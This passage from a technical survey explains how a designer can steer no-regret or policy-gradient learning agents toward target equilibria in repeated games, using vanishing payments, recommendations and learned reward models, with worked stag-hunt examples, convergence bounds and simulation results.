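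The larger game requires many repetitions, each with newly initialised agents. Repeating it is easy in a simulator but usually impossible with other people's agents, and it takes substantial computation. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) describes SHAPER, a successor that replaces the original two-part design with a single recurrent network to make scaling easier. Another approach, Advantage Alignment, adds a correction to an agent's ordinary policy-gradient update. According to *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), it works with partial observability and more than two agents, but it too acts through the agent's own behaviour.

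The look-ahead gradient is also reliable only if the designer assumes the right learning rule. In the stag hunt, suppose each agent switches directly to its best action and expects its partner to hunt half the time. With a bonus of 0.4, hunting earns 2.9 and gathering earns 3, so the agent gathers. With a bonus of 0.6, hunting earns 3.1, so the agent hunts. A small change in the bonus has no effect unless it crosses 0.5, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. A designer that assumes the agents take small gradient steps would still predict steady progress from every increase in the bonus. To guard against such errors, the designer would have to plan over many updates and account for its uncertainty about how the agents learn.

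## Steering agents known only to have low regret

In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang and colleagues assume only that each agent has low regret when its rewards include the designer's payments. The designer knows the game and a bound $R(T)$ on each agent's regret after $T$ rounds, but not how the agents update their policies.

The target is a Nash equilibrium in which no agent randomises. Before each round, the designer sets a payment rule for every agent, with payments between zero and a cap $P$. The agents' original rewards lie between 0 and 1. As the number of rounds grows, the designer has to achieve two things:

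- The average payment that each agent actually receives goes to zero.
- The distribution of outcomes, averaged over all rounds, approaches the distribution under the target.

The distance from the target is the sum, over all outcomes, of the absolute difference between an outcome's average probability and its probability under the target. In a one-shot game, this is twice the share of rounds in which play misses the target. Only outcomes affect the distance, so agents may do anything at decision points that play does not reach.

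### Why a fixed budget fails

Zhang and colleagues prove that the total payment must keep growing, even though the average payment can go to zero. The stag hunt illustrates their argument. Suppose the designer can spend at most $B$ over all rounds. Both agents gather in every round in which mutual gathering is an equilibrium given that round's payments, and they have no regret in those rounds. To stop them, the designer must offer at least one agent more than 2 for hunting alone. That agent then hunts while its partner gathers, and the designer has to pay.

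The designer can afford fewer than $B/2$ of these rounds, and then the agents gather forever. The partner may regret not having hunted in the few rounds with a lone hunter, but that regret is bounded, so its average per round goes to zero. These agents therefore have low regret even though the designer has failed to steer them.

Zhang and colleagues use a coordination game in which the agents first play arbitrary equilibria of the game with payments for $B^2$ rounds. Their regret stays below $2\sqrt{T}$ at all times as a result, so even a designer that knows this bound cannot rule out such agents.

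### One-shot games

The conditional payment of Monderer and Tennenholtz is zero once everyone follows the target, but it makes the target only weakly dominant. In the stag hunt, two agents could therefore both gather forever with no regret.

Zhang and colleagues remove this tie with a small bonus $\alpha$. Agent $i$ receives

$$F_i = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if every agent follows the target,} \\ \alpha + 1 & \text{if agent } i \text{ follows it and some other agent does not,} \\ 0 & \text{if agent } i \text{ does not follow it.} \end{cases}$$

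Because the target is an equilibrium, agent $i$ gains nothing by departing from it when the others follow it, and loses $\alpha$. If someone else departs, the extra 1 offsets anything agent $i$ could gain by departing too, because rewards never differ by more than 1. Following the target is therefore better than any alternative by at least $\alpha$, whatever the others do.

Every departure now adds at least $\alpha$ to an agent's regret. Let $\delta_i$ be the share of rounds in which agent $i$ departs. Its regret is then at least $\alpha \delta_i T$. Zhang and colleagues state the bound $R(T)$ for rewards divided by $P+1$, the largest possible reward with payments. Here $P$ is at most 2, so the regret in original units is at most $3R(T)$. Adding up over $n$ agents gives

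$$\sum_i \delta_i \;\le\; \frac{3nR(T)}{\alpha T} \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}, \qquad \text{where } \varepsilon = \frac{4nR(T)}{T}.$$

At least one agent departs from the target in at most a fraction $\varepsilon/\alpha$ of the rounds, so the distance from the target is at most $2\varepsilon/\alpha$. The average payment to each agent is at most $\alpha + \varepsilon/\alpha$, because the agent gets the bonus $\alpha$ in nearly every round and the extra 1 only when another agent departs. A larger bonus makes departures rarer but increases payments once everyone follows the target. Setting $\alpha = \sqrt{\varepsilon}$ balances these effects and bounds both the distance and the average payment by $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

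For two agents with $R(T) = \sqrt{T}$, $\varepsilon$ is $8/\sqrt{T}$. After a million rounds, $\varepsilon = 0.008$, the bonus is about 0.089 and the bound is about 0.18. One or both agents then miss the target in at most 9% of rounds, and each agent is paid at most 0.18 per round, where 1 is the highest possible reward in the game. The bound shrinks only as $T^{-1/4}$, so reducing it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds. Over those extra rounds, the bound on each agent's total payment grows from about 179,000 to 179 million. The designer also has to know the number of rounds in advance, because the bonus depends on $T$.

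Ma, Wu and Zhu (2021), in *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing*, had already solved a version of the problem for one-shot games. Their designer can lower rewards as well as raise them, and it pays only for changes to the rewards of the outcome that occurs. It leaves the rewards for the target outcome unchanged and changes the others so that each agent's target action is better than any alternative by a fixed margin.

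In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each agent earns 3 if both cooperate, but a lone defector earns 4. The designer can leave the reward for mutual cooperation at 3 and change the others so that a lone cooperator gets 3.5, a lone defector gets 2.5, and two defectors get 3 each. Each agent then earns 0.5 more by cooperating, whatever the other does. A designer that could only add rewards would have to add 1 to each agent's reward in every round.

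Being able to lower rewards also speeds up steering. If regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$, then both the number of rounds that miss the target and the total cost grow as $\sqrt{T}$, and their averages fall as $T^{-1/2}$ instead of $T^{-1/4}$. The margin can stay fixed because it costs nothing while the agents follow the target. Zhang and colleagues' designer has to keep its margin small because it pays for it in every round.

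The fixed redesign can fail if an agent's reward at the target is already the lowest the designer may use, because the designer cannot make departing any worse. For such cases, Ma and colleagues shrink the margin over time, slowly enough that the sum of the margins grows faster than the agents' regret. With regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, the best balance between cost and missed rounds brings their averages back to $T^{-1/4}$.

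### Game trees under full feedback

When agents have private observations and act several times, the designer steers play in a game tree, where a strategy specifies an action at every information set. The one-shot payment no longer works directly. Learning algorithms for trees rely on rewards that are linear in the form of the strategy they use, and whether an agent has followed its entire target strategy is not a linear function of that form.

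Under full feedback, Zhang and colleagues use a payment with three parts. Let $z_{-i}$ be the target strategies of everyone except agent $i$. Let $m_i(\pi_i)$ be the sum of the probabilities that $\pi_i$ gives to the agent's own action sequences in the target, which is largest when the agent follows the target. The payment is

$$F_i = \alpha\, m_i(\pi_i) + \big[ J_i(\pi_i, z_{-i}) - J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \big] - \min_{\pi_i'} \big[ J_i(\pi_i', z_{-i}) - J_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) \big].$$

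The first part is the bonus for following the target. The second compensates the agent for the others' departures from the target. Adding it to the agent's original reward $J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$ gives $J_i(\pi_i, z_{-i})$, which is what the agent would have earned if everyone else had followed the target. The third part keeps the payment from falling below zero, and it doesn't affect the agent's choice because it depends only on what the others do. Each agent therefore learns as if the others were already following the target. Since the target is an equilibrium, following it is then a best response, and the bonus makes it the only one.

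In the one-shot stag hunt, when an agent's partner gathers, the second part is $5 - 0 = 5$ for hunting and $4 - 2 = 2$ for gathering. The third part subtracts the smaller of these, 2, from both. Without the bonus, the agent therefore receives 3 for hunting and nothing for gathering. Added to the game's own rewards, this makes hunting worth $0 + 3 = 3$ and gathering worth $2 + 0 = 2$, a difference of 1, the same as when the partner hunts.

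The same payment works in the earlier stag hunt that starts with a coin flip. On heads, the second hunter joins the first. On tails, it is alone and only gathering earns a reward. The second hunter doesn't know how the coin landed. If the first hunter's policy is to gather, the designer pays the second hunter an average of 2.5 per play for a policy of hunting and nothing for a policy of gathering. Hunting is then worth 2.5 and gathering 1, as in the target. The designer can make this payment only because it sees the first hunter's policy even when the coin lands on tails.

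With rewards between 0 and 1, the payment never exceeds 3, and both the average payment and the distance from the target shrink as $T^{-1/4}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. The bounds also increase with the number of leaves, so keeping them constant requires $T$ to grow with the fourth power of that number. If two agents have two actions and two possible observations each, every step has 16 joint outcomes, so three steps produce 4,096 leaves even without counting hidden states. Zhang and colleagues did not try to optimise the bounds' dependence on the number of leaves.

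### When the designer sees only what happened

Under trajectory feedback, payments can depend only on the leaf that play reaches, so in the coin-flip stag hunt, the designer can't make hunting dominant for the second hunter without paying that hunter forever. Zhang and colleagues prove the stronger result that for any fixed cap on payments, there is a game in which steering is impossible.

The game has $n$ hunters. With probability $n/(n+1)$, a randomly drawn hunter acts alone and gets 1/2 for hunting a hare or 0 for hunting a stag. Otherwise, the hunters go out together and choose in turn, starting with a random one. If anyone hunts a hare, the hunt ends and everyone gets 0. If everyone hunts the stag, each hunter gets 1. When choosing, a hunter cannot tell which of these situations it is in.

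There is an equilibrium in which everyone goes after the stag, worth $1/(n+1)$ to each hunter, and another in which everyone goes after hares, worth half as much. Suppose the hunters are in the second. A hunter that switched to stags would lose 1/2 whenever it was alone, which averages $1/(2(n+1))$ per play. The designer can make up for this loss in only two places:

- It can pay a hunter for going after a stag alone. But hunters also do this in the target, so the payments would never stop.
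- It can pay the first hunter in a group for choosing the stag when the next one chooses a hare. This never happens in the target, but a given hunter is in this position in only one play out of $n(n+1)$. To offset the loss, the payment would have to exceed $n/2$.

If the cap is 5 and there are 20 hunters, the second payment covers at most half of the loss. The rest must come from payments that continue when the hunters play the target. Zhang and colleagues describe hunters that all go after hares whenever this is an equilibrium of the game with payments, and otherwise play some other equilibrium. These hunters never have any regret, but in every round either welfare is well below the target's or the expected payments are above a fixed positive amount.

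Steering becomes possible again if the cap can grow with the number of rounds. The payment rule, TrajectorySteer, pays each agent $\alpha$ if every agent followed the target on the path that play took. If any agent departed from the target, each agent that followed it gets $P$ and the rest get nothing. An agent that had no chance to act counts as having followed the target.

In the coin-flip stag hunt, suppose $P$ is greater than 2. On heads, the first hunter gets at least 5 for hunting if the second also hunts, and $P$ if the second gathers. Gathering earns it only 2, so hunting is better in both cases. The second hunter may keep gathering for a while, because when it tries hunting it is usually alone. But as the first hunter hunts more, more of the second's hunts are joint. Once the first hunts on more than 40% of heads, hunting is better for the second as well, even though the target was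 never dominant for it.

As in this example, each agent may have the right incentives only if the others follow the target. The general proof handles this circularity by setting $P$ high. If two agents depart from the target in the same play, the second could have earned $P$ by following it, so low regret makes such plays rare. In the remaining plays, at most one agent departs. Its incentives are nearly the same as in the target, and the bonus $\alpha$ is enough to make it follow.

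Let $\ell$ be the number of leaves and let $\varepsilon = R(T)/T$, this time without the factor $4n$. Zhang and colleagues set $\alpha = 4\sqrt{\ell}\,\varepsilon^{1/4}$ and $P = 2\sqrt{\ell}\,\varepsilon^{-1/4}$, and prove that, for large enough $T$,

$$\text{average payment} \le 8\sqrt{\ell}\,\varepsilon^{1/4}, \qquad \text{distance from the target} \le 2\sqrt{\varepsilon}.$$

If regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$, the average payment falls as $T^{-1/8}$ and the distance as $T^{-1/4}$, while the cap rises as $T^{1/8}$. The summary at the start of the paper gives $T^{-1/8}$ for both the payment and the distance, but the theorem and its proof support $T^{-1/4}$ for the distance.

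The guarantee on payments takes an extremely large number of rounds to become useful. In the coin-flip stag hunt, which has only five leaves, the bound on the average payment takes $10^{16}$ rounds to reach 0.18, compared with a million rounds in a one-shot game. After $10^{16}$ rounds, the bound on the distance from the target is only 0.0002.

### Targets in which agents randomise

The payment rules so far need a target that tells each agent exactly what to do. Zhang and colleagues give an example where the best equilibrium requires agents to randomize. Two agents choose A or B, and each gets 1 if they match and −1 if they don't. A third agent, which has no choices, gets −10 if they match and 0 otherwise. Welfare is −8 when the two match and −2 when they don't, but a mismatch is not an equilibrium because either agent would switch. In the best equilibrium, both agents flip fair coins, and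 average welfare is −5.

Vanishing payments alone cannot keep the agents in this mixed equilibrium. Each agent is indifferent between A and B there, so a payment that breaks the tie pushes the agent towards one action instead of making it randomise. If the payments are too small to rule out matching, the agents can match in every round without regret.

The designer can solve the problem by doing the randomising itself and privately recommending an action to each agent. Following the recommendation requires no randomising by the agents, so the designer can make it the target in an enlarged game that includes the recommendations. The earlier payment rules then apply. The agents don't have to follow the recommendations at first, since the payments give them a reason to learn to.

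In this way, the designer can steer agents to any Bayes-correlated equilibrium, a plan of recommendations that each agent does best to follow if the others do. These equilibria include every Nash equilibrium and the correlated recommendations in the game of chicken. The designer stops making recommendations once two agents have disobeyed, which limits the number of leaves in the enlarged tree to roughly the cube of the original number. This designer has more power than one that can only change rewards, because it sees the whole state when it makes a recommendation and can therefore also reveal hidden information.

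Instead of computing the target before it starts, the designer can run its own low-regret algorithm to choose recommendation plans. The algorithm's reward is the designer's objective minus a penalty for whatever the agents could gain by disobeying. Under full feedback, the average payment, the distance from obedience and the shortfall from the best equilibrium all shrink as $T^{-1/6}$. This works even if, unknown to the designer, the agents can use only some of the strategies in the tree, as long as they can obey. Zhang and colleagues left open whether a designer with trajectory feedback could do the same in game trees.

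### Simulations with known rewards

Zhang and colleagues first simulated the coin-flip stag hunt with agents that used multiplicative weights, an algorithm that shifts probability towards actions that have done well. Without payments, agents reached the good equilibrium only from the closest of the four starting points shown. With payments that faded as the agents learned, play moved to the good equilibrium from the other three as well.

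They then tested TrajectorySteer in four larger games:

- a three-player version of Kuhn poker, a very small poker game;
- Sheriff, in which a smuggler can bribe an inspector;
- Battleship on 2 × 2 grids;
- a ridesharing game in which two drivers compete for passengers.

The agents used CFR+, a faster variant of counterfactual regret minimization, and played ten rounds before any payments began. The designer computed the best equilibrium in advance. In the three general-sum games, this was the one with the highest welfare. Kuhn poker is zero-sum, so the designer maximised the first player's reward there.

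The designer kept $P$ constant and adjusted $\alpha$ according to how far play was from the target, instead of using the theorem's values of $\alpha$ and $P$, which Zhang and colleagues call very extreme. In most cases, a $P$ of 8 or less was enough to bring the agents exactly to the target in a finite number of rounds. Higher values sped up convergence but cost more. The impossibility result for constant caps thus applies to specially constructed games with many agents rather than to these benchmarks. But all the agents used the same efficient learning algorithm, so the tests provide little evidence about agents that merely satisfy the regret bound.

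### Learning the agents' rewards while steering them

All these payment rules require a target that is an equilibrium, and the designer has to know the agents' rewards to find one. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed that the designer of a one-shot game doesn't need to know these rewards in advance. The designer can learn low-regret agents' rewards to any desired precision by paying them, in a number of rounds polynomial in the size of the game, and then use the learned rewards to steer the agents.

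*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) extends this approach to game trees with trajectory feedback. The designer knows the structure of the game, the chance probabilities and its own objective, but not the agents' rewards. The algorithm, Learn-Compute-Steer, combines three tasks.

#### Learn

The designer finds out how much an agent prefers one action to another by offering payments of known size. In the stag hunt with all rewards divided by 5, an agent whose partner gathers gets 0.4 for gathering and 0 for hunting. The designer knows only that the difference between these rewards lies between 0 and 1. It pays the partner 2 for gathering, which is more than the partner could gain by doing anything else, and then tries paying the agent 0.25 and 0.75 for hunting.

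With a payment of 0.75, the agent earns more by hunting, and its low regret ensures that it hunts for at least three quarters of the test. The designer concludes that the gap is at most 0.75 plus a margin of error. With a payment of 0.25, gathering is still better, but only by 0.15, so the test may be inconclusive. The two payments are far enough apart that at least one of the tests is always conclusive. The designer then repeats the procedure on the narrower range.

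If each agent's regret in a test of $N$ rounds is at most $\sqrt{N}$, the first two tests take 9,216 rounds each and have a margin of error of 0.05. The gap must therefore be below 0.80. Later tests have to be longer because the remaining range is smaller. Reaching a precision of $\varepsilon$ takes a number of rounds proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, which is the best possible dependence on $\varepsilon$ up to logarithmic factors.

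These tests reveal only the differences between an agent's rewards for its own actions, but the designer can work out the equilibria from those differences alone.

Game trees make learning harder in two ways. The designer can test a choice only when play reaches its information set, so the number of rounds grows with $1/\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the probability of reaching that set. The tested agent's alternatives may also lead to branches where the designer cannot see whether the other agents would follow their prescribed strategies. The designer therefore promises the tested agent a higher payment if another agent departs from its strategy, so that a possible departure cannot make an alternative look worse than it is.

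The designer runs these tests for every combination of deterministic strategies, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the size of the tree. Yorulmaz and Başar prove that learning the complete table takes a number of rounds almost proportional to the table's size, so a better test could not avoid this growth.

#### Compute

From the estimated rewards, the designer calculates what each agent could gain by disobeying a given recommendation plan. It then runs two competing algorithms, one that looks for a plan that scores well on the designer's objective and one that looks for the most profitable way to disobey that plan. The designer is seeking the best extensive-form correlated equilibrium, in which agents receive recommendations as play unfolds and no agent gains by abandoning them at any point. Both algorithms improve a little in every round, so the designer never has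 to solve the whole optimisation problem at once.

#### Steer

The designer makes recommendations from the average of the plans found so far and pays according to TrajectorySteer. It uses about $T^{3/4}$ of the $T$ rounds for learning and the rest for steering. With two agents and a million rounds, there are 31,622 learning rounds, the bonus is 0.18 and the cap is about 90 times the highest reward.

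With high probability, the average payment falls as $T^{-1/8}$. The distance from the target and the shortfall from the best equilibrium fall as $T^{-1/4}$. All three rates hold up to logarithmic factors. The table compares the results for regret of order $\sqrt{T}$.

| Setting | Cap on payments | Average payment | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot game, known target | Constant | $T^{-1/4}$ | $T^{-1/4}$ |
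| Tree, full feedback, known target | Constant | $T^{-1/4}$ | $T^{-1/4}$ |
| Tree, full feedback, target found during play | Constant | $T^{-1/6}$ | $T^{-1/6}$ |
| Tree, trajectory feedback, known target | Grows as $T^{1/8}$ | $T^{-1/8}$ | $T^{-1/4}$ |
| Tree, trajectory feedback, unknown rewards | Grows as $T^{1/8}$ | $T^{-1/8}$ | $T^{-1/4}$ |

Not knowing the agents' rewards barely changes the rates but makes the constants much larger. The 31,622 learning rounds in the example would be too few for even the first pair of tests for two different reward gaps, and the tests for trees take longer.

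#### A stronger assumption about the agents

In Learn-Compute-Steer, the designer shows every agent a label, called a context, before each round. Each agent must keep a separate learning process for every context and have low regret within each one, not just over the whole run. The designer uses a new context for each test and one context for all steering rounds.

Ordinary low regret would not make the tests reliable. An agent whose total regret may grow as $\sqrt{T}$ can ignore the payments for roughly the first thousand of a million rounds and still satisfy the bound. A designer that ran a short test in those rounds would learn nothing about the agent's rewards. If the test uses a new context, the agent has to respond to the payments during the test.

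A learner that carries habits from one situation to the next may not meet this condition. For example, a single neural network that trains on all rounds could keep hunting after a test that paid it to hunt. Yorulmaz and Başar make the same assumption as *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*. They name relaxing it as an important open problem, along with extending the method to partially observable Markov games (their term for POSGs) without first unrolling them into trees.

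#### Experiments with unknown rewards

Yorulmaz and Başar ran 20 simulations of a stag hunt in which each agent gets 1 if both hunt and 0.6 if both gather, while a lone hunter gets 0 and its partner 0.7. As in the earlier stag hunt, hunting is a best response only if the partner hunts with a probability of at least two thirds. The designer wanted to maximise welfare.

The agents learned to follow recommendations after the first few updates, but the recommendations took longer to improve. At first, the designer recommended hunting and gathering about equally often, so agents from ten different starting points moved towards hunting half the time, and then slowly towards always hunting as the designer's plan improved. Once they obeyed, the designer paid only the shrinking bonus. In ten simulations of two-player Kuhn poker, the average payment, the distance from the target and the shortfall also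 decreased over 50,000 steering rounds, after an initial period of adjustment.

The plots show only the steering rounds, so they leave out the time and money spent learning the rewards. The stag hunt was also a favourable case, as Yorulmaz and Başar acknowledge, because the outcome the designer wanted was already an equilibrium without payments.

### Influencing a learner without paying it

Payments give the designer an advantage over a player that can influence a learner only through its own actions. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) studies such a player, the leader, in repeated one-shot games against a single low-regret learner. The leader aims for its Stackelberg value, the most it could get by committing to a strategy, possibly a randomised one, if the learner then plays its best response. Earlier work shows that a leader that knows the learner's rewards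 can get arbitrarily close to this value in most games.

If the leader does not know the learner's rewards, no strategy guarantees it its Stackelberg value against every low-regret learner. The proof uses two games that differ only in the learner's rewards, and the result holds even if the leader knows it is playing one of these two. For any leader strategy, some low-regret learner reveals so little about which game it is in that, in one of them, the leader falls short of its Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round.

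A payment can reveal the rewards of a learner known only to have low regret, because it adds a known amount to the reward for one action. Once that amount exceeds the gap between the action's original reward and that of the best alternative, the learner incurs regret if it doesn't choose the paid action. A leader that can only choose its own actions must rely on the incentives already in the learner's rewards, which the leader doesn't know.

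Besides payments, the two results differ in that the designer who pays also assumes low regret within each context. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar point to earlier work suggesting that a leader can learn to steer without payments if the learner has low adaptive regret, meaning low regret over every stretch of rounds, not just the whole run. This condition also prevents the learner from ignoring its incentives during a short test.

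Knowing something about the learning rule also helps the leader. It can reach its Stackelberg value if it first estimates the learner's rewards accurately enough in a vanishing share of the rounds, then chooses a strategy to which the learner's best response stays the same even if the estimates are slightly wrong. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar show that the leader can make such estimates if the learner has two actions and always adjusts its strategy in a direction that raises its reward. The leader can also make them for a learner with any number of actions that uses stochastic mirror ascent, a family of gradient methods, if it knows the learner's step sizes and exact update rule.

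## Steering agents whose learning rule or costs are unknown

A designer that knows only that its agents have low regret cannot predict their next update, so its guarantees may take a very long time to become useful. Huang and colleagues plan over a few hundred updates instead, by assuming that the agents follow one of several learning rules known to the designer. Their agents are Markovian, meaning that the next joint policy depends only on the current joint policy and the current rewards:

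$$\pi^{t+1} \sim f(\cdot \mid \pi^t, R + F^t).$$

Here $f$ is the learning rule and $F^t$ is the payment rule at learning step $t$. Plain and natural policy gradient both fit this description. An agent whose optimiser keeps a running average of past gradients does not, because two agents with the same policy could update differently. If the agents remember only their last few updates, the designer can still use the model by treating the policies and payments from those updates as one larger state.

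### Learning as a process the designer controls

The designer can treat the agents' learning as a Markov decision process. The state is the agents' joint policy, the action is the payment rule, and $f$ gives the transition probabilities. The designer incurs a cost of $C(\pi^t, F^t)$ at every step and receives $\beta G(\pi^{T+1})$ at the end. A designer that knows $f$ can solve this problem with ordinary reinforcement learning in a simulator.

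If the designer does not know $f$, it has to find out while it is steering, because it gets only one run of $T$ steps and cannot reset real agents to their earlier policies. It does know the game, and it has a simulator for each of $K$ candidate rules $f_1, \dots, f_K$, one of which is the true one. Before the run, it uses these simulators to find a strategy $\psi$ that chooses each payment from everything observed so far:

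$$\max_{\psi} \; \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}_{\psi, f_k}\left[ \beta\, G(\pi^{T+1}) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(\pi^t, F^t) \right].$$

The designer does not retrain $\psi$ during the run. The strategy adapts to the real agents because it prescribes different payments after different histories.

A good average could hide a failure under one candidate. Huang and colleagues prove that a large enough $\beta$ prevents this. Call the difference between the best possible score and the expected final score the gap, and suppose that some strategy has a gap of at most $\varepsilon/K$ under every candidate. If payments are capped at $P$, each play has $H$ steps and there are $n$ agents, then any

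$$\beta \ge \frac{P\,n\,H\,T\,K}{\varepsilon'}$$

ensures that the optimal strategy has a gap of at most $\varepsilon + \varepsilon'$ under every candidate. With such a $\beta$, the average gap is at most $(\varepsilon + \varepsilon')/K$, and since gaps are never negative, no single one can exceed $K$ times the average. The condition is very cautious. In a stag hunt with a cap of 10, 500 steps, two candidates and $\varepsilon' = 0.01$, it requires a $\beta$ of two million, whereas weights of 20 to 70 were enough in the experiments.

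### Why a path to the target exists

The guarantee is useful only if some strategy can reach a small gap. Huang and colleagues prove that one exists for agents that use the natural policy gradient, provided that the agents start with a positive probability of every action, $G$ does not change abruptly, and the cap and the number of steps are large enough. The agents' update is

$$\pi_i^{t+1}(a) \propto \pi_i^t(a)\, e^{\eta A_i(a)},$$

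where the advantage $A_i(a)$ is how much more reward action $a$ brings than the agent's current policy does on average. The update adds $\eta A_i(a)$ to the logarithm of each probability, apart from a constant that keeps the probabilities summing to 1. The proof chooses payments that cancel the advantages in the original game and replace them with ones proportional to $\log(\pi_i^*(a)/\pi_i^1(a))$, where $\pi^*$ is the target. The agents then cover an equal share of the distance at every step and arrive after $T$ steps. Adding the same constant to the payments for all actions makes them non-negative without changing the updates.

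In the stag hunt, suppose both agents start with a 20% chance of hunting, the target is 99%, and they make 500 updates with a step size of 0.01. The log-odds of hunting must rise from −1.39 to 4.60, so hunting must earn 1.196 more than gathering at every update. Without intervention, the difference is $3q - 2$, where $q$ is the probability that the partner hunts. The designer therefore adds $3.196 - 3q$ to the reward for hunting. This bonus starts at 2.60 and falls to 0.23.

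The natural policy gradient never brings a probability to exactly 0 or 1, so agents can approach a deterministic target but never reach it. If the agents' estimates of their advantages are noisy, the designer can recalculate the remaining distance after each update. As long as the estimates point in roughly the right direction on average and are not too large, the expected squared distance to the target shrinks by at least a fixed percentage at every step. The proof then requires a cap on payments that grows exponentially with $T$ to cover the worst runs, though Huang and colleagues note that payments will usually stay far below it.

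The target does not have to be an equilibrium, because the score depends only on the joint policy after the last update. The designer could use the same construction to make agents cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. The agents would go back to defecting once the payments stopped, but this would not affect the score.

### Planning over a belief about the learning rule

A strategy that depends on the whole history is hard to train because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with $T$. If there are few candidates, the designer can summarise the history by the current joint policy and a belief, meaning a probability $b^t(k)$ for each candidate. It updates the belief by Bayes' rule after every step:

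$$b^{t+1}(k) \propto b^t(k)\, f_k(\pi^{t+1} \mid \pi^t, R + F^t).$$

The designer faces a POMDP in which the learning rule is the hidden part of the state. The agents' policy and the designer's belief about the learning rule contain all the information relevant to the designer's decisions, so a strategy based on these two can be optimal.

Huang and colleagues tested this on the stag hunt with two candidates. The agents used the natural policy gradient with a step size drawn at random for each update, averaging 0.7 under one candidate and 1.0 under the other, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The designer saw each step size after the update but could not tell from a single one which candidate was true. A run counted as successful if final welfare was within 0.01 of the maximum of 10. The table shows averages over 25 starting policies.

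| Strategy | Success, true average 0.7 | Cost | Success, true average 1.0 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built for an average of 0.7 | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Built for an average of 1.0 | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Based on the belief | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

If the designer overestimates how fast the agents learn, it pays them too little and usually misses the target. If it underestimates their speed, it reaches the target but spends 46% more than necessary. The belief-based strategy avoids most of the misses and most of the overspending, though it still fails in 13% of cases with the slower agents. Its training was unstable, and Huang and colleagues kept the version with the smallest gap.

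The standard for success was strict. Welfare is $4 + 6pq$ if the agents hunt with probabilities $p$ and $q$, so both had to hunt about 99.9% of the time to meet it. A pair that hunted 99% of the time would count as a failure, even though it would need no payments to keep moving towards hunting.

### Exploring first when there are many candidates

With thousands of candidates, the belief becomes too large, so Huang and colleagues divide the run into two phases. For the first few steps, the designer chooses payments that make the agents reveal their learning rule. It then picks the candidate under which the observed updates were most likely, and plans the remaining steps as if that candidate were known to be correct.

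The first phase can be short if, for every current policy of the agents, some payment makes the candidates' predictions of the next policy differ by at least a fixed amount. The number of steps needed to identify the rule then grows only with $\log(K/\delta)$, where $K$ is the number of candidates and $\delta$ is the permitted probability of error. For a 1% chance of error, 59,049 candidates need only about three times as many steps as two, if the candidates are equally easy to tell apart in both cases.

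The test had ten agents that each chose between A and B. They had no original rewards, and the designer's score was the probability that all ten chose A. Each agent started with a one-third chance of choosing A, so the initial score was about 0.00002. Some agents learned more slowly if the designer paid them more than a certain threshold, which let them collect payments for longer. Each agent's threshold could be 0.25, 0.75 or infinite, so there were $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ candidate combinations of thresholds.

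Small payments can't distinguish the types of agent, because all the agents respond normally until a payment exceeds their threshold, so the designer has to try larger ones. A trained exploration strategy identified the agents with nearly 100% accuracy after 30 steps, while random payments took more than 300. Huang and colleagues therefore used 30 steps for exploration and the other 470 for steering. The gap and the cost were close to those of a designer that knew the types from the start. The final gap was much larger when the 30 exploration steps used random payments.

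The designer could handle this many candidates because the agents' types were independent. It kept three probabilities for each agent, 30 numbers in total, instead of one for each of the 59,049 combinations. If the agents' learning rules depended on one another, it could not simplify the problem this way.

### Seeing only what the agents do

So far, the designer has seen the agents' policies exactly. This is unrealistic when the policies are neural networks with thousands of parameters, and the agents' owners may want to keep the policies private. Huang and colleagues therefore also tested a designer that saw only recent play.

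Two agents moved on a 3 × 3 grid with a stag in one corner and hares in the opposite one. They started in the other two corners, two moves from either target. Reaching the stag together earned each agent 0.25, and reaching the hares together earned each 0.1. An agent that reached the hares alone earned 0.2, and the other earned nothing. Going for the stag alone earned nothing. After each catch, the agents returned to their starting corners, so a pair that always hunted the stag could earn 2 each in a 16-step episode.

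The agents learned by proximal policy optimization. Before each payment decision, the designer observed 256 episodes and fed them into a neural network. The network set eight bonuses, one for each agent in each of four situations, such as both agents reaching the stag. Agents that received these payments learned to hunt the stag together, while unpaid agents learned to go for the hares. Training the designer took about 48 hours on one graphics processor for each of five random seeds.

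An appendix describes this setting as a POMDP whose hidden state at step $t$ combines the agents' joint policy $\pi^t$ and the play $\tau^t$ it produced. The designer observes only $\tau^t$. Huang and colleagues call such a process $m$-decodable if the current observation and the last $m$ observations and payments determine the hidden state. The designer's strategy then needs only these recent observations and payments as input.

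Recent play may not reveal the policy if the agents avoid some situations, as in the hunt that the first hunter can cancel by gathering. The grid test was also easier than a fully partially observable problem because the agents saw the positions of everything on the grid and the designer trained against a simulator with the correct learning rule. Huang and colleagues did not test a designer that had to infer both the policies and the learning rule from play.

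### When the true rule is missing from the list

All of this assumes that the true learning rule is among the candidates. If it is missing, the designer comes to believe whichever candidate best explains the updates, and the strategy may be wrong even if the designer is certain. The 13% success rate shows how badly this can go, since a designer whose only candidate was 1.0 would have used that strategy on the slower agents.

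A near match gives some protection. Let $\varepsilon_0$ be the largest difference, over all policies and payments, between the probabilities that the true rule and its closest candidate assign to any set of next policies. Huang and colleagues show that replacing the true rule with this candidate changes the expected final score by at most

$$T\,\varepsilon_0\,G_{\max},$$

where $G_{\max}$ is the highest possible score. The change in total cost is at most $T^2 \varepsilon_0$ times the highest cost of a single step.

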